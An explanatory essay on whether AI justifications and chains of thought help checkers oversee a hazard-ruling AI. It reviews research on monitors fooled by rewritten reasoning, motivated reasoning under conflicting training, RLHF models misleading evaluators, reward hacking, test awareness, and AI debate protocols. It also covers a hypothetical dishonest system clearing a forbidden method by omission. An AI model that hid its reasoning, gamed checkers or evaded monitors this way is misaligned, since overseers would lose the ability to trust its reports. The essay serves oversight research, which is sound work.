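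The product of those two shares is 1.5 in 100,000, although the review gives it as 1.5 in 10,000. The error slightly weakens the review's argument that OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even this small share exceeds the training in nearly all published experiments on the subject, because the correct figure makes the margin ten times smaller. OpenAI regards the size of its runs as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check this. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments put more samples under pressure than any of the affected models had received, but they tested other properties of the text, which may change at a different speed.

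The review also states that its verdict depends on trusting OpenAI, since the published material would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good. A laboratory that buys a hazard system has to rely on similar trust, because it can't inspect the training that shaped the system's reasoning.

This has happened at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected Opus 4.6 on a smaller scale. A promise not to grade the chain of thought is therefore more reliable if an automatic check enforces it.

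### Grading only the justification

One compromise is to grade only the justification and leave the chain of thought alone. The system reasons privately, then submits a harm pathway, and the developer rewards it for sound links in that pathway. Shao and colleagues did something similar, using a reward formula that scores the proof and self-assessment the model submits.

The separation preserves the chain of thought as evidence that has not been directly optimized. A checker can compare it with the justification and look for considerations that appear in only one. However, the developer can't directly penalize faults that the chain of thought reveals. If it shows that the system restricts whatever senior chemists dislike, the developer may only use this to find the fault in the training data. The separation also puts all the pressure to persuade on the justification, the text that the checker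 relies on most.

The pressure on the justification can still reach the chain of thought, because reinforcement learning normally strengthens everything the model wrote before a reward, including its reasoning. An invented case with numbers shows how. Suppose a system's chain of thought sometimes notes that link 4 is untested. When it does, the justification admits this 80 percent of the time, and otherwise only 10 percent of the time. Graders accept 40 percent of justifications with the admission and 90 percent of those without. The chance of acceptance is then

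- 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50 if the chain of thought notes the problem
- 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85 if it does not

Training would therefore make the private note rarer, even though no grader read it. If graders rewarded accurate admissions, as the formula for proofs does, the pressure against the note would weaken or reverse. The developer's choice of what to reward in the justification therefore matters as much as whether the chain of thought stays ungraded.

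The pressure can spread in other ways. The same network writes both texts, so a habit it learns in one may carry over to the other. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on reasoning that earlier training shaped. Some training methods penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which favours familiar-looking reasoning even when no one grades it.

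Redwood Research reports that researchers have observed this spillover from graded outputs to reasoning, and thinks it may well do more harm than the small amount of accidental grading. Astra's reasoning also became harder to monitor, apparently without significant direct grading, which suggests that leaving the chain of thought ungraded isn't enough to keep it easy to monitor. Neither observation shows how large the effect would be in a system trained to write harm pathways.

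A developer could test whether pressure on the justifications also affects the chain of thought by training two copies of the same model on the same dossiers. She would reward one copy for justifications that graders accept and the other only for correct rulings, and leave both chains of thought ungraded. Before and after training, she would add a note from a senior chemist to some dossiers and count how often each copy's reasoning mentions the note when the note changed the ruling. If mentions fall further in the first copy, the pressure has affected its chain of thought. The dossiers need known correct rulings, so she would have to use invented products like Tolvite.

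The leak would be smaller if a different model wrote the justification. OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean up a chain of thought before users see it, so that the original can stay unrestricted. The developer could train this second model to write clear pathways without changing the one that makes the rulings. But the justification would come from a model that had not made the decision. If the second model's reward depended on acceptance, training would still favour dropping the sentence about the untested binder, though a checker with access to the original reasoning could still find it.

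## When do justifications persuade a checker of a wrong ruling?

A model rewarded for getting its justifications accepted will tend to leave out the sentence about the untested binder. The omission doesn't improve the ruling, but it leaves the checker one fewer weakness to notice. She may even judge the ruling less accurately than a checker who saw only the ruling and the dossier. Researchers have measured this effect in AI checkers, and older experiments on people suggest the same.

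### Principles that conflict with training

A hazard system's training may well conflict with its rules, because its developer trains it to finish research projects and then adds a written rule that it must restrict dangerous ones. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) sets up a small version of such a conflict to see how it affects a model's reasoning.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that a chatbot ought to refuse. The other four used everyday choices. One version of the model learned to recommend the safe option, another the risky option, a third a smaller benefit now, and a fourth a larger benefit later. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with reasoning and then an answer, and training pushed it towards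 the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

They then tested each model on about 60 new questions. The prompt now contained a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of what the model had learned. In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on. They still reasoned through the principles but distorted them to fit the trained answer. In one case, the principles favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate benefit and played down the principle about creating value by remarking, "I may not even need it in a year".

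Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner who already favours a conclusion plays up the support for it and plays down the objections. The prompt probably encouraged this, because in the four everyday settings it asked the model for its view of the right answer before taking it through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the principles from the start. Models then complied more on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training, and motivated reasoning usually still rose, though less smoothly. A developer might therefore ask for the harm pathway before the ruling, but this order may not remove a slant.

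Exame describes an Anthropic experiment with a similar result. Researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that planted hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

### How to score a slant

Howe and Carroll had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave it the principles, the question, the reasoning, and an explanation of motivated reasoning that included some signs of it, such as logical jumps and vague statements. Two models they tried first refused to score most of the HarmBench responses because of their content.

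To check the scores, one of the researchers rated 50 cases by hand, all from a late round of training in one setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. The second figure sounds better than it is. Two raters who picked scores at random, with all five equally likely, would land within one point of each other 52 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck of this kind:

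κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With the scores grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, kappa was 0.80. That is good agreement, but there was only one human rater, who was also one of the paper's authors.

### The monitor that did worse with more to read

The monitor in the main experiment was Llama 3 8B without the extra training. Companies often use small models as monitors because they are fast and cheap. The monitor judged whether each response kept to the spirit of the principles, once from the final answer alone and once with the chain of thought as well.

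The monitor flagged some responses that broke the principles when it saw only the answer, but approved them when it also read the reasoning. The number of such cases rose during training in every setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the same role, made this error in at most 2 of about 60 cases at any stage of training.

The rise may not mean that the reasoning became more persuasive, because the models also broke the principles more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. Suppose a model breaks them in 10 of 60 cases early on and in 50 of 60 later, and its reasoning misleads the monitor in a fifth of the violations both times. The count rises from 2 to 10 although the reasoning is no more persuasive. Howe and Carroll also counted only the violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but missed when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning may have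 helped it catch others that it had missed from the answer alone, and a small model may reverse some verdicts whenever its input gets longer.

The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so they give no error bars, and they trained all their models from a single small one. A real developer is unlikely to train a system entirely on examples that contradict its later rules. The researchers ask whether data containing 5 percent of such examples would produce the bad behaviour 5 percent of the time or never.

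Gemini's resistance suggests having a small monitor read everything and pass doubtful cases to a large one, but Howe and Carroll point out that the small monitor won't pass on a case if the reasoning has convinced it. Sending the large monitor a random sample of approved cases as well would catch some of the cases missed this way.

Reading the chain of thought helped a monitor catch OpenAI's model that cheated on programming tests, which seems to contradict these findings, but that model often admitted the cheating there. OpenAI expects such admissions to matter more as agents take on more complex work, because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code can be very hard to find from the code alone. The models trained on conflicting goals wrote something closer to a defence than an admission. A justification is a defence by definition, so the gains monitors get from reading chains of thought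 are a poor guide to what checkers will gain from reading justifications. Even chains of thought may mislead a capable monitor, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results in AISI's simulation suggested.

### Slanted and still truthful

Motivated reasoning is a fault in the reasoning itself, while unfaithfulness is a fault in how the text reports it. Howe and Carroll stress that the two are independent. A model can reason evenly and then give a false account of how it did so. It can also report slanted reasoning accurately, and so pass every test of faithfulness.

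In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a system to keep projects moving, then tells it to restrict any gas likely to destroy 5 percent of the ozone layer. The file on a new gas contains an older estimate of 16 percent and a newer one of 3 percent. The system clears the gas and gives as its reason that the newer estimate is based on better data. When a tester deletes the newer estimate, the system restricts the gas, so its stated reason did influence the ruling.

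Next the tester swaps the figures, making the older estimate 3 percent and the newer one 16 percent. A system that consistently favored newer data would now restrict the gas. The slanted system clears it again, this time arguing that nobody has confirmed the newer estimate. A reasonable checker who read either justification alone would accept it, but the two apply opposite standards to the same kind of evidence.

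The experiments with safe and risky options have the same mirrored form. One model had learned to recommend safe options but had principles that favored risky ones, and the other had the opposite combination. Both models justified the recommendations they had learned to make. A developer can build mirrored dossiers for a hazard system without knowing the right ruling on either, as long as she knows that the same standard should lead to different rulings on them.

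### When the text is the only clue

In those experiments, the final answer was enough to reveal the violation, because a recommendation to gamble plainly breaks a principle that favours safety. That may be why the stronger monitor did so well. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) examines cases where only the reasoning reveals the fault.

The study used 1,095 records of AI agents passing the automatic check on a programming task without doing the intended work, and 984 records of honest solutions. A monitor gave each record a suspicion score, and a cheat counted as caught if it scored at least as high as the 95th percentile of the honest solutions. About 77 percent of the cheats show up in the agent's actions, for example when it writes the expected result straight into the output file. In the other 23 percent, a monitor that saw only the actions missed the cheating, but one that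 also read the reasoning caught it.

Another model then rewrote the reasoning to look innocent. Every command and every output stayed the same. The monitor for this test was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different model family than the rewriter. On a sample of 209 cheats from the harder group, its detection rate fell from 96 percent to 4 percent. On a random sample of all the cheats it fell much less, from 98 to 73 percent. Most of that smaller fall comes from the harder group, which makes up 23 percent of the cheats and lost 92 points:

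0.23 × 92 ≈ 21 points

If a developer published only the overall figure, her monitor would seem to catch nearly three in four cheats, even though it would catch almost none of the cheats for which she needed it to read the reasoning.

The rewritten text was almost entirely accurate about what the agent had done but gave a false purpose for it. A separate judging model scored its claims about commands and outputs 0.96 for accuracy, compared with 0.97 for the original text. Changing the words without changing the meaning lowered detection only from 91 to 85 percent on a small sample, so the monitor was not just reacting to an edit.

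Innocent-looking reasoning reduced detection more when the agent had done hollow or partial work (from 99 to 64 percent) than when it had tampered with a program or a measurement (from 97 to 87 percent). Wrong clearances are more like the hollow work. They are usually wrong because the system failed to do something, such as look for reactions on the surface of clouds, and an omission leaves little in the record for a checker to find.

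Instructions gave the monitor almost no protection. Shiromani and Richter told one monitor to distrust the narration and judge only whether the commands accomplished the task. Its average suspicion score still dropped from 0.84 to 0.14, although the commands were identical, so the narration evidently still affected the score. They warned another monitor about the rewriting and showed it two examples, and it caught 20 percent. Of the defences they tried, only information from outside the record helped much. For a harm pathway, that would mean measurements, independent literature or a recalculation.

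The near-total failure occurred under controlled conditions, and agents did not produce it on their own. The researchers instructed three models to cheat on 27 tasks and adjusted the monitor to each model's own honest work. The monitor caught all 127 resulting cheats, 13 of them narrowly, and still caught 124 after the rewriter had changed the reasoning. But only 16 of the 127 involved actions that looked fairly innocent, so this part of the study had few of the difficult cases. The agents also got no feedback from the monitor, whereas a hazard system would get plenty if its developer rewarded it for each justification that a checker accepted.

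Using a more capable checker therefore only partly solves the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resisted persuasion when the answers exposed the violations, but a newer model was persuaded when the violations were not visible in the answers. A ruling on an unforeseen method is closer to the second, harder case, at least until someone runs an experiment.

### What explanations do to human checkers

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on a reward that approximates people's judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

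In a follow-up, the researchers replaced that reward with one that depended only on whether the result was correct. In question answering, this gave the model no reason to improve its explanations, which were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". In programming, where the model earned reward only if its program passed every test, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. For a hazard ruling, an unsure checker is safer than one who is confidently wrong, since she knows she has to look further, but the text has not helped her confirm correct rulings.

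Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. In one of their examples, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she must either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system highlights a route, she can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall.

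They support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, judged by whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone (complementary performance). The explanation made the answer easier to verify in five of the experiments, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, participants also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues (2021), whose participants judged the sentiment of texts and answered logic questions.

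The pattern is striking, but perhaps a little too neat. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results of each experiment. The pattern would be more convincing if someone sorted the explanations before running the experiments.

Most of the unhelpful explanations described how the AI had reached its recommendation, typically by highlighting the words or listing the features that counted most. A person can know that a defendant's age weighed heavily in a prediction of reoffending and still be unable to tell whether he will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to a single decision, though useful for predicting how the system will perform on other cases. The syllable-matching system illustrated both points.

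A harm pathway can work like the highlighted route in the maze if the checker can test its links. A system that reports "no route" has nothing comparable to highlight, because a route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no way through. Most clearances also lack comparable evidence for a checker to test.

Explanations that don't let people verify an AI's recommendation can do harm. In several of the studies that Fok and Weld review, simply having an explanation raised people's trust in a recommendation, and in one this happened regardless of the explanation's quality. People who read an explanation before forming their own view may stay anchored to it, while others seem not to engage with its content at all. If the AI is right more often than the person, this extra trust improves their joint accuracy without anyone checking the recommendation, and the explanation will look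 successful in an experiment that reports only average accuracy.

None of these experiments involved hazard rulings. Participants estimated apartment prices or looked for fake reviews. A toxicologist reading about toxicology may be harder to sway, though her expertise would help less with a method that nobody had foreseen.

### Scoring checkers with and without the justification

A developer can measure directly whether justifications help her checkers. She collects rulings that she knows to be correct or wrong, and gives all the checkers the ruling and the dossier. Half of them also get the justification. She then scores the correct and the wrong rulings separately, because the average depends on how many there are of each:

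accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × d

Here q is the share of rulings that are correct, a is the share of correct rulings that checkers accept, and d is the share of wrong rulings that checkers reject. In the following invented results, 900 of 1,000 rulings are correct.

| | Without the justification | With the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings accepted | 720 of 900 (80%) | 828 of 900 (92%) |
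| Wrong rulings rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 85.8% |
| Accepted rulings that are wrong | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 70 of 898 (7.8%) |

Accuracy rises by almost eight points even though the checkers catch half as many wrong rulings. Accepting every ruling would raise accuracy further, to 90 percent, because 90 percent of the rulings are correct.

The justification raises a by 12 points and lowers d by 30, so accuracy rises when 12q is greater than 30(1 − q), which means when more than about 71 percent of the rulings are correct. The developer of a more reliable system can therefore more easily mistake persuasion for help, because overall accuracy can rise even though checkers catch fewer of the wrong rulings.

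To tell whether the justification helps checkers verify a ruling or only makes them readier to agree, she can compare how often they accept correct rulings with how often they accept wrong ones. Without the justification, they accept 80 percent of correct rulings and 40 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 40 points. With it, they accept 92 percent of correct rulings and 70 percent of wrong ones, a gap of 22 points. Greater readiness to agree would raise both rates, as happens here. If the justification helped checkers verify the ruling, the gap should widen, but it narrows.

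Whether the justification is still worth having depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example, it keeps checkers from rejecting 108 correct rulings but leads them to accept 30 more wrong ones. The checkers therefore do better without it if accepting a wrong ruling is more than 3.6 times (108 ÷ 30) as bad as rejecting a correct one. For a clearance that could lead to mass casualties, accepting a wrong ruling is surely far worse than that.

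Detection rates should also be reported separately for wrong restrictions and wrong clearances. Suppose that 100 wrong rulings consist of 60 restrictions and 40 clearances, and that checkers still catch 30 of them. If those 30 are 27 restrictions and 3 clearances, checkers miss 37 of the 40 wrong clearances. The overall detection rate of 30 percent would not show this, just as the pooled figure did not show the monitor's failure on cheats that only the reasoning revealed.

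Such a test needs many wrong rulings. A random sample of 100 rulings from this system would contain about ten wrong ones, and with ten in each group, a fall from 60 to 30 percent is about 1.4 standard errors. With 50 in each group, it is about 3.2. The developer could reach that number by adding invented dossiers like the one for Tolvite. She should let the system write the justifications for its own mistakes, because justifications she wrote herself would mostly test how persuasive she is. If the system makes too few mistakes, she can instruct it to argue for the wrong ruling, which is closer to a worst case.

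She could also have the same checkers judge each ruling before and after they read the justification, and count the changes in both directions. The fall from 60 to 30 might consist of 35 wrong rulings that they stop rejecting and 5 that they newly reject. But people who have already made a judgment may be harder to sway, so this design could understate the effect on someone who reads the justification first. An AI checker avoids this problem because the developer can run it separately with and without the justification.

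A third group is worth the expense. Its members would get the numbered links with their quantities and sources, but not the surrounding argument. If this group's gap between correct and wrong rulings is wider than that of both other groups, the links help checkers and the argument hinders them. The developer should then send checkers only the links.

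## Can a weaker checker verify a pathway, or the claim that none exists?

Sending checkers only the links works for a restriction, because a restriction is based on a specific route to harm. If every link in that route holds, the method is dangerous and the checkers can stop there. A clearance has no links to send, because it claims that no route to harm exists, including routes nobody has thought of, and no single pathway can establish that.

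A mistaken or dishonest system also does more damage by wrongly clearing a method than by wrongly restricting one, because a wrong clearance lets the work go ahead. A system trying to use a forbidden method, perhaps because training had rewarded it for finishing projects, would only have to report that it had looked for a pathway to harm and found none. It would gain nothing by inventing a false pathway. A rule that demands a harm pathway for every restriction makes a false clearance easier, since the system can then clear a method by writing nothing.

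### Clearances that one number can settle

Some claims about every possible route are easy to check. Tolvite threatened the fishpond because a winter's supply of the grit contained 1 kg of phosphorus. Suppose a winter's supply of a rival product contains only 5 g. The pond holds 1,000 m³ of water, so even if all the phosphorus ended up there, it would add 0.005 mg per litre, a hundredth of what Tolvite was expected to add. That limit holds for drains, wind and any route nobody has imagined, because none of them can deliver more phosphorus than the product contains. Chemists used similar accounting to measure how long CFCs last in the air, regardless of what removes them.

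But a limit like this covers only one mechanism. The phosphorus figure would not show whether the rival's binder is poisonous to fish. A clearance should therefore state which harms it excludes by such a limit and which it excludes only because the system found no route. A weaker checker needs help with the second group.

### Training a model to be checkable

One form of help is to train the stronger system to write things that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do. Training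 goes in rounds:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct, and train a new verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. They keep that verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning.
3. They stop when the misleading solutions score as high as the helpful ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

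In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The misleading prover needed more training each round to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, so the verifier was apparently getting harder to deceive. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than this one, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. When the training used the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging helpful solutions over successive rounds, although no human had taken part in the training. They became worse at judging misleading solutions, but that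 result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate. It solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the prover trained only for correct answers, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee instead train one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for the verifier while keeping the answer. The translator gains reward for convincing text when the solver was right and loses reward for it when the solver was wrong. With small models, the translated solutions were correct 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver's own solutions and 22.3 percent for Kim and Lee's version of the original game. They did not test whether people could follow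 the translations.

The game could well make the pathways behind restrictions easier to check. It needs problems with known answers, which a developer could supply from old cases and invented dossiers. Clearances are harder to improve this way, because a clearance that omits a route may contain no false sentence for the verifier to catch. A misleading solution to a mathematics problem, by contrast, contains its mistake. When GPT-4 graded the solutions piece by piece, the worst piece of a misleading one still scored very low, even in late rounds.

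### Debate about one disputed link

Debate gives a second AI system the job of looking for a harm pathway that the first left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two systems argue for different answers to a question before a human judge, with each rewarded only if the judge picks its side. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

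In a debate about a hazard ruling, one system, Alice, clears a method, and her opponent, Bob, has to name a route to harm. Alice must then point to a link in that route she says is false, and the judge examines only that link. If the link holds, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to see every possible route, but Alice can defend the clearance only if she can find a false link in each route Bob could name.

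Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how little the judge has to do. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, which should be 10. Alice splits that half into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and Bob disputes the second count, which should be 4. After a few more splits, Alice is defending the claim that 99 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 99 by 3.

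They also proved that a debate with perfect play can settle any question in the class PSPACE, even if the judge can do only fast calculations. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. But the theorem lets the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

The judge also needs to see some evidence for herself at the end of the debate. In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not falsify them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Irving and colleagues point out that debating a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. In a debate about a hazard, the disputed link may need a measurement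 that nobody has made.

If Bob names no route, his silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that he would have found a route. Suppose that one method in ten is dangerous, and that Bob finds a route for 80 percent of the dangerous ones and never invents a false one. When he finds nothing, the chance that the method is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If Bob finds a route for only 10 percent of the dangerous methods, the chance is 0.09, hardly lower than before the debate. Bob is often a second copy of Alice, so he is likely to miss the same routes she does.

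### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob may even know that a clearance is wrong and still be unable to win. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report running debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is a claim that something does not exist. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but nobody has publicly found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but cannot say which, since anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number. The same problem recurs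 when the claims are split further, and nearly every small step the judge checks is true.

The claim "No route to harm through the air, and none through the water" has the same form. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might see through the number example, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But in their debates about physics questions, the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

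*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither knows where the flaw is, Alice can't reliably show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and he wins. The paper proves that an honest Bob with computing power not much greater than a dishonest Alice's can win against her on average.

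Suppose Alice clears a method by claiming that 20 routes are all blocked. Bob doesn't know of an open one, but gives each route a 97 percent chance of being blocked. If the routes are independent, the chance that all 20 are blocked is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent, which is far too low for a clearance. Even if Alice is right, she can argue only that Bob's estimate for any one route is three percentage points too low.

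The protocol rejects her argument because the conclusion depends on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. They accept that the rule will also defeat some correct arguments. For hazard rulings this is the safer mistake, but a laboratory could find that hardly any of its harmless methods get through. (The theorem had a hidden flaw of its own. An early version defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers later found and corrected the error.)

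*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily an argument can hide an error. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misrepresented one. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one misrepresented paper is enough to make her wrong, and Bob's chance can fall to 1 in 50. In the paper's protocol, Bob may object that an argument is too sensitive to a few such errors, and Alice then loses.

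By the same arithmetic, a random check can be less likely to catch an error in a clearance than in a restriction. If a restriction rests on one route with seven links and the route fails, a random check has at least a 1 in 7 chance of finding a false link. If a clearance covers 20 listed routes and Alice names one link in each that she says is false, the chance of finding an error may be only 1 in 20. A judge would need 59 random checks for a 95 percent chance of catching one error among the 20, so she would do better to examine all 20 links. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge as a black box that only answers questions.

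An unlisted route is a more serious problem than the odds. The protocol assumes that the judge can tell whether correct answers to the smaller claims would settle the original one. For a clearance, she would have to know that the list of 20 routes is complete, which is what she wanted to find out.

### How well judges do in practice

The experiments closest to a clearance used computer programs. A program is correct only if no input makes it fail, so one failing input refutes the claim that it is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose a solution and a critic agree or disagree with it, while a weaker model judged. They compared this with a judge given only the proposer's defence. On programming problems, the critic improved the judge's F1 score by 14 points in one of three pairs of models and made no real difference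 in the other two. On visual puzzles, it improved the score by 14 to 16 points in both pairs tested.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, which is the right kind of improvement for clearances. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a developer could start with a single critic and give it one chance to name a route.

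Training the debaters adds a risk, because they can learn what sways the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only source of reward. The trained model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, whose reward rose as the first model's fell, kept the judge's verdicts about as accurate throughout training. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent with training on the true answers.

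In early runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. A hazard system trained that way would restrict nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which they admit leaves less room for nuance. The seven links of the ozone pathway take about 150 words to state without any of the evidence for them.

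Debate has made human judges more accurate, but not enough to rely on for a hazard ruling. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still low, since guessing would average 50 percent. A single adviser who argued for one answer produced no gain.

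Their results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, found the opposite ranking of people and models. On disputed claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy, and human judges reached 70.1 percent. A model may already know a good deal about COVID-19, but that knowledge would not help it judge an unforeseen method.

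Carro and colleagues also tried panels. Weighting votes by confidence raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer yielded more often than a minority with the wrong one, while diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. A laboratory that wants several AI checkers should therefore use different models rather than run one model several times.

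Rhetoric can sway a judge even when an opponent argues back. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then reworked one side's speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or an early framing of the case. The evidence stayed essentially the same. Among 369 human judges, the reworked side gained 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only the versions that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes manipulation already selected for its effect. Rewarding a debater during training would apply the same kind of selection.

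### Planting hazards to count the misses

Whoever looks for routes, whether an opponent in a debate or the system itself, the checker needs to know how many it misses. A developer can measure this by planting dossiers with a known route to harm among the ordinary ones. Suppose she plants 60 and the search finds the route in every one. The true miss rate may still be above zero. The highest rate p that would produce no misses in n cases at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

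(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if none of 60 planted hazards is missed, she can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a thousand, she would need 3,000 planted hazards without a miss.

As with Bob's silence, the chance that a cleared method is dangerous depends on how common hazards are. With a miss rate of 5 percent and no harmless methods wrongly restricted, about one cleared method in 2,000 is dangerous if 1 percent of all methods are hazardous, and about one in 21 if half are.

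The rule of three also assumes that the planted hazards resemble the real ones, but the search will probably do better on routes that people knew how to plant than on unforeseen ones. A fairer test would ask a model to rule on a hazard that became known only after its training text ends, such as asking a model trained on text up to 1984 to rule on CFCs. Training such a model would be expensive, and results on a few historical surprises would be weak evidence about the next one.

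Another assumption is that the system misses hazards by accident. A dishonest system could report all 60 planted routes and omit the one method it wanted to use. If it can recognise a planted dossier, its perfect score is no evidence that it would report that method. The developer should therefore put the planted cases in real projects, in the same format and with the same kinds of reward at stake. Apollo Research reported signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that this will be hard to do convincingly.

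Planted routes can also show how many real routes a search misses in one dossier. Suppose someone plants 12 routes in a dossier, and the search finds 9 of them along with 6 real ones. It finds three-quarters of the planted routes. If it finds real routes at the same rate, there are 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 of them, and it misses two.

### Comparing two searches

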